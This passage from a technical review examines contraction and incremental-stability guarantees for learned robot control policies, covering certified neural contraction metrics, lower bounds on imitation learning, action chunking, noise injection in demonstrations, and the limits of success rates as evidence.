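The appendix also derives the Jacobian of one step of a common discrete sampler. It is proportional to I − cJ with c > 0, so here too lowering J makes gaps grow.

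If the code follows the printed formulas, the penalty works against contraction during sampling, but it may not always do so. In two-dimensional tests, Abyaneh and colleagues observed that sampled actions concentrated near the demonstrated ones, the opposite of what the printed penalty should cause. The appendix also allows for networks that predict the clean action instead of the noise. For such a network, sampling contracts when the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of its Jacobian is below m, so a penalty on large eigenvalues would encourage contraction.

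### Benchmark results and the risk of merging actions

For offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset, Abyaneh and colleagues added the penalty to an existing method called EDP. These are average normalized returns on the D4RL benchmark, calculated from their results for 14 tasks with ten training runs each:

| Tasks | EDP | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium-expert data | 104.4 | 104.7 |
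| Locomotion, medium data | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| Locomotion, medium-replay data | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 44.9 | 53.6 |
| Maze navigation | 20.0 | 26.1 |

The average score over all 14 tasks rose from 61.2 to 65.7. More than a quarter of this gain came from a single kitchen task, whose score rose from 32.9 to 51.0. In imitation learning on the Robomimic benchmark, the average success rate rose from 64 to 78 percent for the base method, and from 88 to 90 percent in a comparison of policies with a stronger network architecture. The benefits were largest with a tenth of the training data. On D4RL, training took 14 percent longer than with EDP.

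The best γ, chosen separately for each task by performance, ranges from 0.001 to 100. EDP has no γ to tune, so this selection favours the new method. The experiments also don't show that contraction caused the gains. A penalty on J makes the network less sensitive to its input, which often helps when data are scarce, whether the gaps between the sampler's trajectories shrink or grow.

Strong contraction would do harm when demonstrations contain several good actions. Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (action −1), half steer right (action 1), and the sampler starts from standard Gaussian noise. With an action between −0.5 and 0.5, the robot might hit the obstacle. To keep at most 1 percent of samples in that range, a symmetric sampler must stretch the middle 1 percent of the noise, an interval of width 0.025, across a width of 1. The distance between some trajectories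 must therefore grow about 40-fold. If these distances never grew, at least 38 percent of samples would fall in that range.

Abyaneh and colleagues recognize this danger. They rely on the prediction loss to keep distinct actions apart. They also suggest keeping γ small or applying the penalty only in the last sampling steps, when each sample is already near one of the actions. In their tests, performance fell when γ was too large.

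### Why a small penalty is not a proof

Even a penalty with the right sign would only test the condition at sampled points. Consider the learned field

ẋ = −x + 0.1 tanh(1000x)

on the interval from −1 to 1. Its derivative is negative except within 0.003 of zero, where it rises to 99. If a designer checks 200 random states, there is a 55 percent chance that none of them falls in this narrow band, and the penalty is then exactly zero. But the system has stable equilibria at about −0.1 and 0.1, so two trajectories that start just either side of zero end up 0.2 apart.

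More samples make missing a violation less likely but cannot rule it out. A low average penalty doesn't rule out a large violation either, because an average of 0.01 is compatible with a violation of 10 at one in a thousand sampled states.

A proof needs either a limit on how much the contraction expression can change between samples or a bound that covers a whole box of states.

### Bounding a controller and metric over boxes

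*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* puts bounds of this second kind into the training loss. The method trains a controller π and a metric M = ΘᵀΘ + aI together, where Θ(x) is the output of a network. It needs the plant's equations, which provide the closed-loop Jacobian J. For a required rate c, it forms the matrix

G = a(J + cI) + Θᵀ[Θ̇ + Θ(J + cI)].

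Moving all terms of the contraction inequality to the left side gives G + Gᵀ, so the system contracts where the symmetric part of G has no positive eigenvalue.

Interval arithmetic bounds each entry of G over a box by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit. These limits can be much too wide when a variable appears several times. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x by −1 and 1 because it treats the two occurrences as unrelated. The order of multiplication therefore affects the limits, even when the expressions are equivalent. In a one-state example from the paper, the usual form of the contraction expression has limits of −5.75 and 1.5, which don't prove contraction, while the equivalent form 2G has limits of −5 and 0, which do. In practice, the method uses linear bounds on the networks, which are usually tighter than plain intervals.

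The training loop has these steps:

1. Divide the region into boxes and bound every entry of G on each box.
2. Find the largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of any matrix within those bounds could have.
3. Find an upper bound on M in the same way.
4. Change the weights to reduce any positive eigenvalue from step 2 and any excess of M over its allowed limit.
5. Stop when neither remains, since the bounds then prove contraction throughout the region.

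A theorem by J. Rohn makes step 2 feasible for ten states. A 10 × 10 matrix with a lower and an upper limit for each entry has 2¹⁰⁰ extreme cases, but the theorem reduces these to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

The test system was a simulated quadrotor with ten states. Along each axis, the certified region allows positions within 10 metres of the origin and velocities of up to 5 metres per second. It also allows two tilt angles of up to 22.5 degrees, yaw of up to 90 degrees, and thrust within a third of its hovering value. Training on 100 boxes took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and gave a rate of 0.1 with an overshoot of at most √50, or about 7.1.

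The researchers did not prove that this region is forward-invariant, and some simulated trajectories left it before returning. They guarantee tracking only if a tube around the planned trajectory fits inside the region, so the usable starting errors are much smaller than the region's size would imply. For a hovering quadrotor, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians is the nearest boundary. Dividing this limit by the overshoot gives a maximum starting error of about 0.056, or 5.6 centimetres if only the position is wrong. This figure uses the paper's simplest estimate of the tube, and the true tolerance may be larger. The proof also places no limit on the controller's inputs.

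### Counterexamples and rounding errors

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) separates learning from proof. For fixed dynamics, a learner trains on sampled states and proposes a metric M. A verifier then either certifies M on the whole region or returns the points where the check failed. The learner adds these points to its data and retrains.

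One of the verifiers uses a grid. Let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of the contraction expression divided by the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), so that contraction requires h ≤ 0. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no state is further than τ from a grid point, it is enough that

h ≤ −Lτ at every grid point.

The verifier computes L from the equations instead of estimating it from samples. It also rounds every bound in the unfavourable direction so that rounding errors cannot produce a false certificate.

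Preciado tested this on the earlier system ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁², with both coordinates between −2 and 2. With 2,001 grid points per side, 19 of 20 runs produced a certificate at rate 0.4. Training and verification typically took about half a second each per round. One certified metric had L = 19.7, so h had to be at most −0.028 at every grid point.

With only 121 points per side, that metric would need a margin of 0.46 and would fail the check, although it is valid. On this coarser grid, with a fixed training margin of 0.05, only one run in 20 succeeded. Training stopped improving the metric once it met that margin, but verification required a larger one. A failed check may therefore mean that the metric is wrong, the grid is too coarse or the estimate of L is too high.

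Finer grids soon become impractical as the number of states grows. From the two-state results, Preciado estimates that a uniform grid would need about 2.5 × 10⁵ points for two states, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. An adaptive verifier divides only the boxes that remain undecided. On a system with three states between −1 and 1, it certified 11 of 20 runs, with a median of about 10,000 boxes. The other nine runs reached the box limit without being certified.

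Preciado also used a small neural network for the metric on the two-state system. It needed 8,001 grid points per side and 11 seconds of verification per round, and 13 of 20 runs succeeded. But a short calculation shows that the constant metric diag(12, 1) also certifies this system at the same rate, so the network was not necessary. Before training a neural metric, a designer should check whether a constant one is enough.

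Neither of these regions is forward-invariant. In the two-state system, a trajectory from (2, 2) leaves through the top of the square. For a model of two generators in a power grid, however, Preciado did prove forward invariance. The states are the difference δ between the rotor angles and the rate ω at which it changes, with

δ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −ω/2 − [sin(δ + π/3) − sin(π/3)].

All 20 runs certified contraction at rate 0.05 on the square where both states lie between −0.25 and 0.25, typically after about 0.4 seconds. Some trajectories leave this square, but an energy function never increases along them, so the states in the square below a certain energy form a forward-invariant region. This region covers angles from about −0.21 to 0.24 radians and rates of up to about 0.15. It is convex, so any two trajectories that start in it converge.

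No run succeeded on the squares two and three times as wide. When Preciado gave the verifier eight times as many boxes, two of the 20 metrics for the middle square passed. Training on a fixed set of samples, without feedback from the verifier, also succeeded in all 20 runs on the smallest square, so this test shows no clear benefit from the counterexamples. Here too, a constant metric was enough for the smallest square.

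### Checking discrete-time networks

Both methods above differentiate the closed-loop dynamics. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, avoid this, so that their method also covers controllers with rectified linear units. For a closed loop x_{k+1} = F(x_k), they compare the next states of x and of a nearby state x + δ:

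[F(x + δ) − F(x)]ᵀM(F(x))[F(x + δ) − F(x)] ≤ ρ²δᵀM(x)δ.

This is the earlier discrete-time condition, but it uses the actual gap after one step instead of the Jacobian's estimate of it. If it holds for some ρ < 1, for every x in a connected, forward-invariant region and every δ up to a fixed size, the system contracts there at any factor per step slightly above ρ. Longer gaps also shrink, by the earlier argument about connecting paths.

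The condition compares two numbers instead of testing a matrix, which suits α,β-CROWN, a program that proves inequalities about neural networks. The program computes a linear lower bound for an expression over a box. If the bound is inconclusive, it splits the box and repeats the calculation on the parts, in parallel on a graphics processor. Avoiding the Jacobian means searching over both x and δ, which doubles the number of dimensions.

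Li and colleagues prove forward invariance before they check the metric. They train a Lyapunov function V and use the same program to show that V decreases at every step from states where V is below some level, and that the next state stays inside a chosen box. They then check contraction on the states below that level. They report the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum with a neural controller that observes the full state. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) presents the contraction check for a region already known to be invariant.

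The published certificates differ in what they say about trajectories:

| Source | System | Certified region | Forward invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* | quadrotor, 10 states | positions within 10 m, tilt within 22.5° | not proved |
| Preciado | polynomial, 2 states | square, −2 to 2 | false for the square |
| Preciado | polynomial, 3 states | cube, −1 to 1 | false for the cube |
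| Preciado | two generators, 2 states | square, −0.25 to 0.25 | proved for a smaller energy region |
| Li and colleagues | pendulum with neural controller, 2 states | states below a level of V | proved first |

### When the certified equations are themselves learned

A verifier proves contraction for the equations it receives. If those equations are a learned model f̂, the real system may still fail to contract. Preciado gives a condition under which the certificate transfers. Suppose the verifier has shown that the largest eigenvalue of the contraction expression is at most −η throughout the region. The true dynamics contract in the same metric if

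η > μδ₀ + 2m₂δ₁.

Here δ₀ is the largest error in the learned velocity, δ₁ is the largest error in its Jacobian, μ bounds how fast M varies, and m₂I is an upper bound on M.

For one certified metric on the two-state polynomial system, η was 0.039, μ was 1.87 and m₂ was 5.94. In Preciado's test, the certificate transferred only when both errors were below about 0.003. The error in the Jacobian accounted for most of the allowance.

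A good fit to the velocities does not limit that error. The field −x + 0.1 tanh(1000x) is never more than 0.1 away from −x, but its derivative at zero differs from that of −x by 100. The earlier disturbance bound D/λ requires only the velocity error, but it allows the learned and true trajectories to remain some distance apart.

Preciado also fitted a quadratic model to 300 noise-free observations of the polynomial system, and the certificate for this model did transfer. That test used the true equations to bound both errors over the whole region. For a real machine, a finite set of measurements cannot bound the Jacobian error without further assumptions about how sharply the true dynamics can vary.

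## From local guarantees to claims about learned policies

The certificates in the previous section require equations for the plant. For most learned policies, nobody has equations good enough for verification, and designers can prove properties of only part of the closed loop. These may be properties of the sampler that generates actions, the plant without its policy, or the expert that supplied the data. None of them automatically carries over to the whole closed loop.

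### Two times

A generative policy runs its sampler again for each observation, and the plant then moves for one step of physical time. Contraction in generation time means that two runs of the sampler with the same observation but different noise converge. Contraction in physical time means that two copies of the plant converge from different states, which give the policy different observations.

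Take the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, and a sampler that generates an action a by following

da/dτ = −10(a − 0.6x)

from τ = 0 to τ = 1, with x held fixed. The gap between any two runs shrinks by a factor of about 22,000, so the action is almost exactly 0.6x whatever the noise. The closed loop is then x⁺ = 1.1x. The sampler is extremely reliable, and the state grows by 10 percent at every step.

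The closed loop can also be stable when the flow that generates the action does not contract. Under da/dτ = −0.5x, the velocity does not depend on a, so gaps between runs never shrink. The action is a₀ − 0.5x, where a₀ is the initial noise, and the closed loop is x⁺ = a₀. The state stays as small as the noise, and any deviation disappears after one step.

Contraction of the sampler helps limit how strongly the action responds to the observation. Suppose the sampler contracts at rate λ, and a change in the observation changes the sampler's velocity by at most L times the size of that change. By the disturbance bound, two runs from the same noise with observations x and y give actions at most (L/λ)|x − y| apart. The plant above halves gaps by itself, so the closed loop contracts if L/λ is below 0.5. In the unstable example, L is 6 and λ is 10, so L/λ is 0.6. The guarantees for manifold-stable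 flow matching and contractive diffusion policies concern a single observation, so they don't bound L.

### A direction that the demonstrations never show

In the earlier behaviour-cloning example, the plant was unstable and the cloned policy failed by doing nothing. A stable plant doesn't remove the problem. Let x₁ be the position along a demonstrated path and x₂ the deviation from it, with

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + u.

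The expert applies u = 0, so its closed loop is the same as the plant, which halves any deviation at each step. All demonstrations have x₂ = 0. A learned policy u = 0.6x₂ gives the correct action at every recorded state, so it has no error on training or held-out demonstrations. But its closed loop is x₂⁺ = 1.1x₂, so a deviation of 0.001 in x₂ grows to about 14 in 100 steps.

The learned closed loop does not contract. If it did, the earlier disturbance bound would make a low error on the expert's states enough to keep the learner close to the expert. Instead, the error along the learner's own trajectory is 0.6|x₂|, which grows with the deviation it causes.

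Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a version of the favourable case. Suppose the learned closed loop is incrementally input-to-state stable, so that the effect of a disturbance is at most C times its size and shrinks by a factor ρ per step. If the policy's action changes at most L times as fast as the state, the extra cost of running the learner is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its error on the expert's states. This factor does not depend on the number of steps. However, it is difficult to establish that the learned loop is stable when the plant is unknown.

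In the example, a cautious learner could choose u = 0 wherever it has no data. Simchowitz and colleagues construct plants for which no such safe choice exists.

### Two plants that the data cannot tell apart

Their construction starts with two linear plants, each with its own expert. With one choice of its free parameter, the equations are:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁⁺ | 1.25x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁ | −0.9375x₁ + 0.375x₂ + u₁ |
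| x₂⁺ | −0.375x₁ + 0.5x₂ + u₂ | 0.5x₂ + u₂ |
| expert's u₁ | −1.25x₁ − 0.375x₂ | 0.9375x₁ − 0.375x₂ |
| expert's u₂ | 0.375x₁ | 0 |

Both plants are stable without any input. Plant A's eigenvalues are both 0.875, and plant B's are −0.9375 and 0.5. Each expert also stabilizes its own plant, and the two closed loops are identical, with x₁⁺ = 0 and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

Suppose every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0. Then x₁ stays at zero, and both experts apply u₁ = −0.375x₂ and u₂ = 0. The recorded states and actions are the same for both plants, so the learner cannot identify the plant from such data, however much it has.

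A linear policy that matches these demonstrations must have u₁ = ax₁ − 0.375x₂, with a gain a that the data don't determine. Under this policy, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a in plant A and by −0.9375 + a in plant B. Plant A is stable only if a lies between −2.25 and −0.25, and plant B only if a lies between −0.0625 and 1.9375. These ranges don't overlap. The best compromise, a ≈ −0.156, makes x₁ grow by about 9 percent per step in both plants, or about 7,800-fold in 100 steps.

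Plant A is stable without input because a positive x₁ drives x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. Choosing a = 0 still fails there because the learner copies the expert's −0.375x₂, which cancels this pull. The policy u = 0 would keep both plants stable, but it would not imitate the expert on the demonstrated states.

Adding a correction term −kx₁ to u₁, to pull the state back to the demonstrated axis, sets a = −k. In plant A, the state then converges to the axis for k between 0.25 and 2.25. In plant B, the state overshoots the axis by more each time once k exceeds 0.0625, because that plant already reverses the sign of x₁ at every step. A designer cannot determine from demonstrations alone whether the correction will help.

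### The theorem

Two further steps turn this pair into a theorem about learning. A learner could reproduce a linear expert exactly from noiseless data, so x₁ would never leave zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the demonstrations in a separate region, where the expert's action depends on an unknown nonlinear function. This action sends the state exactly to the origin. The learner only approximates the function, so its action sends the state slightly away from the origin in the x₁ direction. A smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin, so the argument about the gain a then applies.

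The theorem covers "simple" policies. In a simple policy, the action depends only on the current state, the mean action is a smooth function of that state with bounded slope and curvature, and any randomness around the mean has the same distribution in every state. Deterministic networks with smooth activations are simple in this sense, as are policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size.

Let n be the number of demonstrations and H the number of steps. A learner can get its average error on the expert's states down to about ε = n^(−s/k), where s describes the smoothness of the unknown function and k its number of inputs. But for every learning algorithm that returns simple policies, some plant and expert in the family make the extra cost of running the learner at least a constant times

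min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)),

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the policy's mean. Every plant in the family is exponentially incrementally stable, both without input and under its expert.

For s = 2 and k = 4, ε falls as 1/√n. Adding 100 steps to the task raises the first term about 130-fold, so keeping that term at its old value would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. Because of the second term, the theorem's bound is weak for policies that may be steep or sharply curved.

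The result holds however the learner uses the data, so it applies to behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning, and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. It requires the plant to be unknown, because a learner that knew the plant could consider only policies that stabilize it, although finding one might take a lot of computation.

One companion theorem allows the plant to be unstable without its expert. The lower bound then becomes a constant times min(2^H · ε, 1) and holds for every kind of policy, including policies with memory, though the state dimension must grow with the logarithm of H. A second theorem shows that ordinary behaviour cloning works, with a penalty that grows only linearly in H, if the expert stabilizes the plant and the states it visits spread out smoothly in all directions. Demonstrations that always have x₂ = 0 fail this last condition completely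 because their states have no spread in the x₂ direction.

These worst-case results prove that stability of the plant and the expert is not enough, but they do not show how many real robots resemble plants A and B.

### Policies that escape the bound

Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the escapes with a plant x⁺ = ±ρx + u, where the learner knows ρ > 1 but not the sign. Let ρ = 1.5. Any linear policy u = kx multiplies the state by at least 1.5 in size for one of the two signs. Several less regular policies do better:

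- A policy that alternates between −1.5x and 1.5x hits the right sign within two steps and sends the state to zero.
- A policy with memory can infer the sign from one transition and then cancel the motion.
- A policy that picks −1.5x or 1.5x at random, with equal chances, reaches zero with probability one half at each step. After five steps, there is a 3 percent chance that it has not yet succeeded, and the state is then 243 times its initial size.
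- A deterministic policy can switch sign between nested shells around zero. If the sign is wrong, the state grows into the next shell, where the sign is right. This policy changes faster and faster near zero, so it is not smooth.

The random policy has a mean of zero, which is perfectly smooth, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the size of its randomness depends on the state, as it can in a diffusion policy. Strong contraction in generation time would remove this randomness, since it makes the sampler return nearly the same action each time for a given observation. If that action also varies smoothly with the observation, the policy is close to the kind the theorem covers.

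The experiments compared several methods on a four-dimensional version of the construction, with 8,192 training trajectories and test runs of up to 32 steps. Behaviour cloning with a squared loss drifted most, and its deviation in the x₁ direction increased during training while its validation loss fell. Diffusion policies drifted less, especially when they executed four or eight actions before observing the state again. Random inputs caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and random inputs eventually deviated less than every learned policy. They scored well only because the test measures deviation and not whether the robot does anything useful. The plant was also designed to cause problems, so the results confirm the mechanism but give little evidence of how often it occurs.

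### Action chunking on a stable plant

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a general guarantee for one of these workarounds in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the policy reads the state, predicts the next ℓ actions and executes them all before reading it again. On a stable plant, deviations shrink while the policy isn't reacting to them.

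The theorem assumes that the plant is exponentially incrementally stable without feedback and that the policy's slope is bounded. It also treats each chunk as the result of running a policy π̂ on an internal model f̂, which may be wrong, and assumes that π̂ stabilizes f̂. If ℓ exceeds a threshold that grows only logarithmically with the stability constants and the policy's slope, the closed loop on the real plant is incrementally stable. The total squared deviation from the expert is then at most a constant times the total squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

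The result depends heavily on the assumption about f̂, as the plant x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + u shows. Let π̂ be u = 0.6x₂ again, and let the internal model be x₂⁺ = −0.5x₂ + u, where the coefficient of x₂ has the wrong sign. Together they give x₂⁺ = 0.1x₂, which is stable, so the predicted actions are 0.6x₂, 0.06x₂, 0.006x₂, …. On the real plant, the deviation is 1.1 times its initial value after one step, 0.61 times after two and 0.16 times after four, so executing two actions per chunk is enough for convergence.

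If the internal model is correct, it predicts growth by a factor of 1.1 per step, and the actions are 0.6x₂, 0.66x₂, 0.726x₂ and so on. Executing them produces the same instability as before for any chunk length. The theorem excludes this case because π̂ does not stabilize f̂. It also does not cover a policy that repeats 0.6x₂ for eight steps. Chunking slows the growth under that policy but does not stop it. Each chunk multiplies the deviation by about 1.2, so a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.009 in 96 steps instead of 9.4.

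All three policies output zero when x₂ = 0, so the demonstrations can't distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on this structural assumption and leave open whether to enforce it explicitly or rely on the tendencies of ordinary training.

In simulation, they trained policies on 100 expert trajectories of a task in which a robot arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. The number of predicted actions had little lasting effect on success, but executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved it. This supports their explanation over the idea that chunking helps because predicting further ahead teaches the network better features. The expert was deterministic and the policies observed the full state, so neither missing information nor varied demonstration styles can explain the gain. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no stabilizing controller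 underneath the policy, naive chunking made performance much worse.

### Noise in the demonstrations

For unstable plants, the lower bound rules out any remedy that uses only ordinary demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise of size up to σ to the expert's actions during execution, but record the actions the expert intended. They add noise to only half of the trajectories.

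In the x₂ example with σ = 0.1, the noise produces deviations of about 0.07. At a deviation of that size, the expert's recorded action is 0 while the policy u = 0.6x₂ gives about 0.04, so the error now shows up during training and can be corrected.

Their theorem assumes that the expert's closed loop is exponentially incrementally stable, and that the plant, the expert and the learned policy are smooth. If σ is below a limit set by the smoothness, the total squared deviation over T steps is at most a constant times

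(T/σ²) × (total squared error on the mixed data).

The growth with T is linear instead of exponential. The noise does not have to cover every direction, because policy errors enter the plant through the same inputs as the noise. The noise therefore produces the most data in the directions where errors grow fastest.

Recording the intended actions and including some noise-free trajectories both matter. On HalfCheetah with σ = 1, recording the noisy actions instead was catastrophic. If all the trajectories have noise, a nonlinear plant drifts away from the expert's usual path, and Zhang and colleagues show that a squared error of order σ⁴ can then remain even with a large dataset. When some trajectories were noise-free, increasing the noise in the others improved results in their tests, up to a point. On HalfCheetah, the method performed about as well as DAgger, although it collects its data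 only once.

The theorem still assumes that the expert is stable. This is easier to test than the learner's stability, because an engineer can add noise while the expert acts and see whether it recovers. But the theorem's limits on slope and curvature apply to the learned network as well, and the constant in the bound depends on those limits.

### Does a low-level controller make the plant stable?

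Robot policies often output target positions, and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the arm and controller together form a stable plant for the policy to command, which would justify the assumption behind chunking.

For the arm itself, the argument is sound in simple cases. Take the earlier point mass with a spring and damper that pull it to a commanded position r:

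q̈ = −2(q − r) − 3q̇.

If two such masses receive the same commands, r cancels from the equation for the gap between them, and they converge as before, provided r is an absolute position. If the policy instead commands displacements from the current position, two arms that start 5 centimetres apart and receive the same displacements stay about 5 centimetres apart.

The argument does not extend to objects that the arm moves. Suppose the state includes a block on a table, and two copies of the scene differ by 1 centimetre in the block's position. If the commands keep the arm away from the block, the difference stays at 1 centimetre, so the plant as a whole is not incrementally stable. Pushing may remove the difference if a flat pusher moves the block to the same line in both copies, or increase it if the pusher hits the block in one copy and misses it in the other. A firmly gripped block is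 less of a problem because it moves with the arm.

The assumption is therefore reasonable for free motion but doubtful for manipulation, where designers most often use chunking. The tool-hanging result is good evidence that chunking helps in manipulation, but the theorem does not fully explain why.

### Stability as an assumption about the policy

Some recent methods assume that the policy they start from is stable. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) leave a trained policy unchanged and add a small correction that adapts while the robot runs, to speed up recovery after a sudden change in mass, friction or motor strength. They assume that the policy keeps the robot near a set of normal motions, such as a gait, for all changes within some range. They describe this as "an empirical operating regime rather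 than a certified property" of the network.

For each joint, their gate compares the sign of the correction with the sign of the policy's action. Where the signs differ, it multiplies the correction by a factor κ below 1. They prove that the gate never increases the size of the correction or its opposition to the policy's action, and state that this is "not a stability theorem".

That caution is justified, because the gate helps only if the policy's action is worth preserving. For the policy u = 0.6x₂ on the plant x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + u, the ideal correction is −0.6x₂, which is opposite in sign to the policy's action. The gate reduces this correction to −0.6κx₂, so the closed loop multiplies the deviation by 1.1 − 0.6κ at each step. The deviation shrinks only if κ exceeds 1/6, and with κ = 0 the correction has no effect.

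In simulation with a four-legged robot, they measured how many steps the robot took to regain half of the reward it had lost:

| Change | Policy alone | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Motors at 76% strength | 4,500 or more | 3,962 |
| 15% more mass | 1,950 | 168 |
| 2.1 times the friction | 4,500 or more | 189 |

On two physical robots, the recovery time fell by 19.5 percent. These gains are useful, but recovery time is a measure of reward, and a faster recovery can come with a lower total reward. With weakened motors, a classical adaptive controller took 2,442 steps to regain half of the lost reward, fewer than the new method, but its average total reward was 8,439, compared with 13,520 for the new method.

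Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, make a stronger claim, a guarantee for the whole control system. They combine TaSIL (Taylor Series Imitation Learning) with an adaptive controller that counteracts disturbances and model errors. The distance between the real trajectory and the expert's is at most the sum of two separately bounded parts, one from imperfect imitation and one from the difference between model and reality. With n demonstrations, the imitation part shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, while the other does not depend on n.

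The main assumption is that the model contracts at a known rate λ at every state under the expert's policy. The model is learned from the expert's trajectories and is assumed to be accurate only there, so the data can't confirm the contraction assumption elsewhere.

The adaptive controller also needs the model to contract under the learned policy, but Gahlawat and colleagues note that they assume this only for the expert policy. They propose treating the difference between the two policies as another disturbance, which can work if the difference varies slowly enough with the state. If its slope is at most ℓ and the input matrix has norm at most b, the contraction rate under the learned policy is at least λ − bℓ. This bound guarantees contraction only when bℓ < λ. In the x₂ example, the corresponding discrete-time condition is a slope below 0.5, which the policy u = 0.6x₂ violates.

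TaSIL addresses this slope directly with a training loss that compares both the actions and the derivatives of the learned policy with those of the expert. In the x₂ example, the expert's derivative is 0 and the learner's is 0.6, so the loss would reveal the error. However, demonstrations with x₂ = 0 do not contain the expert's derivative with respect to x₂. Gahlawat and colleagues write that the loss needs only the training data, which is true if those data include derivatives. Zhang and colleagues count access to derivatives among the "exceedingly strong requirements" of earlier methods.

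In their simulation, the expert is a known formula, so its derivatives are available. The system has four states, and the inputs act on all four, which is the easiest case for cancelling disturbances. After training on 20 trajectories, TaSIL alone became unstable when they added model errors and noise, while the combined controller kept the deviation bounded. The test is stronger evidence for the design of the adaptive part than for the assumption that a learned policy contracts.

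### Guarantees that depend on the simulator

Another approach is to check the result of each action in physical time before executing it. *Task Convergent Flow Matching for Generative Robotics* (Paiola, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) does this for manipulation. They define a task error V, such as the distance of a block from its target pose. Before each chunk of actions, their method simulates many candidate actions from a trained flow matching policy and searches for initial noise that leads to a good outcome.

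A chunk that starts with task error V_k is acceptable if V never exceeds (1 + d)V_k during the chunk and is at most (1 − γ)V_k at the end. The allowance d permits temporary setbacks, as when the robot has to move a block away from the target to push it from a better angle. If every chunk is acceptable, the error during chunk k, counting from zero, is at most

(1 + d)(1 − γ)^k V₀.

With d = 1 and γ = 0.2, for example, the task error, measured on the objects, is below 22 percent of its initial value after ten chunks. This is convergence to a target set rather than contraction of the whole state, because two robots may complete the task along different paths and finish in different postures.

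The theorem requires the simulated motion of the objects to match the real one, the robot to execute each chunk in full, and an acceptable chunk to exist and be found every time. If each chunk can end with a task error up to η higher than in simulation, the error at the start of a chunk eventually falls to at most about η/γ, by the same calculation as for disturbances in discrete time. Paiola and colleagues also check the conditions between simulated time points. A certified check needs a known limit on how fast V can change, but in their experiments they estimate this limit from the simulated points, so the check can miss a sharp peak between them. When the search finds no acceptable chunk, the robot executes the best one it has.

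In the block-pushing task Push-T, the success rate over 400 starting states rose from 31.3 percent for the unmodified policy to 88.5 percent with the best version of the method. For stacking three cubes, it rose from 77.0 to 86.0 percent. Both tests ran in simulation, where the planner can predict the outcome of its actions with the same kind of simulator that executes them. Accurate prediction, the hardest condition to meet on a real robot, was therefore likely to hold. Planning also takes seconds per chunk, during which nothing in the scene may move.

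Most of the improvement came from the condition on the end of each chunk, which alone gave a success rate of 86.8 percent on Push-T. Limiting setbacks within a chunk made little difference to success but preserved more progress. One of the learned limits reduced the largest loss of progress in the worst tenth of episodes from 62.8 to 52.3 points out of 100. Requiring the task error to fall throughout every chunk, as a strict Lyapunov condition would, gave success rates of only 54.5 to 60.5 percent.

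### Success rates as evidence

A success rate measures how often a policy reaches a goal within a time limit from the tested starting states. An unstable policy can have a 100% success rate. In the x₂ example, suppose every episode starts with a deviation of 0.001 and succeeds if the deviation stays below 0.05. The policy u = 0.6x₂ then has a success rate of 100% over 40-step episodes and 0% over 50-step episodes.

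A stable policy can also fail every time. With the constant input u = 0.1, the same plant contracts by half at each step but settles at x₂ = 0.2, which is outside the tolerance.

Paiola and colleagues' results show this separation in practice. When they loosened the conditions on each chunk, more chunks passed the check, but fewer episodes succeeded. In a separate test with 200 starting states, they removed the limit that keeps the initial noise typical of the training distribution. Success rose from 86.5 to 96.0 percent, but the share of motions unlike the demonstrations also rose, from 11.3 to 34.1 percent. A designer who chose by success rate would pick the version that more often leaves the region where the data constrain the policy.

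The number of episodes limits the evidence further. If a policy succeeds in all of 50 independent episodes, a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent is still compatible with the result at the 95 percent confidence level. Even a very large test covers only the starting states, disturbances and durations it includes.

Success rates are more informative when an experiment changes only one part of the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues do this when they compare predicting a long chunk with executing one, and the HalfCheetah experiment, in which chunking fails, is another example. These results support a stability explanation, but the experiments don't measure stability.

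A more direct test is to run the policy twice in a simulator, from two nearby states and with the same random numbers, and record the distance between the trajectories. For u = 0.6x₂, an initial gap of 0.001 in x₂ grows to 0.0026 in ten steps, long before any episode fails. The test works only if the initial states differ in the unstable direction, x₂. If they differ only in x₁, both runs keep x₂ = 0, and the test doesn't reveal the instability, just as the demonstrations didn't.
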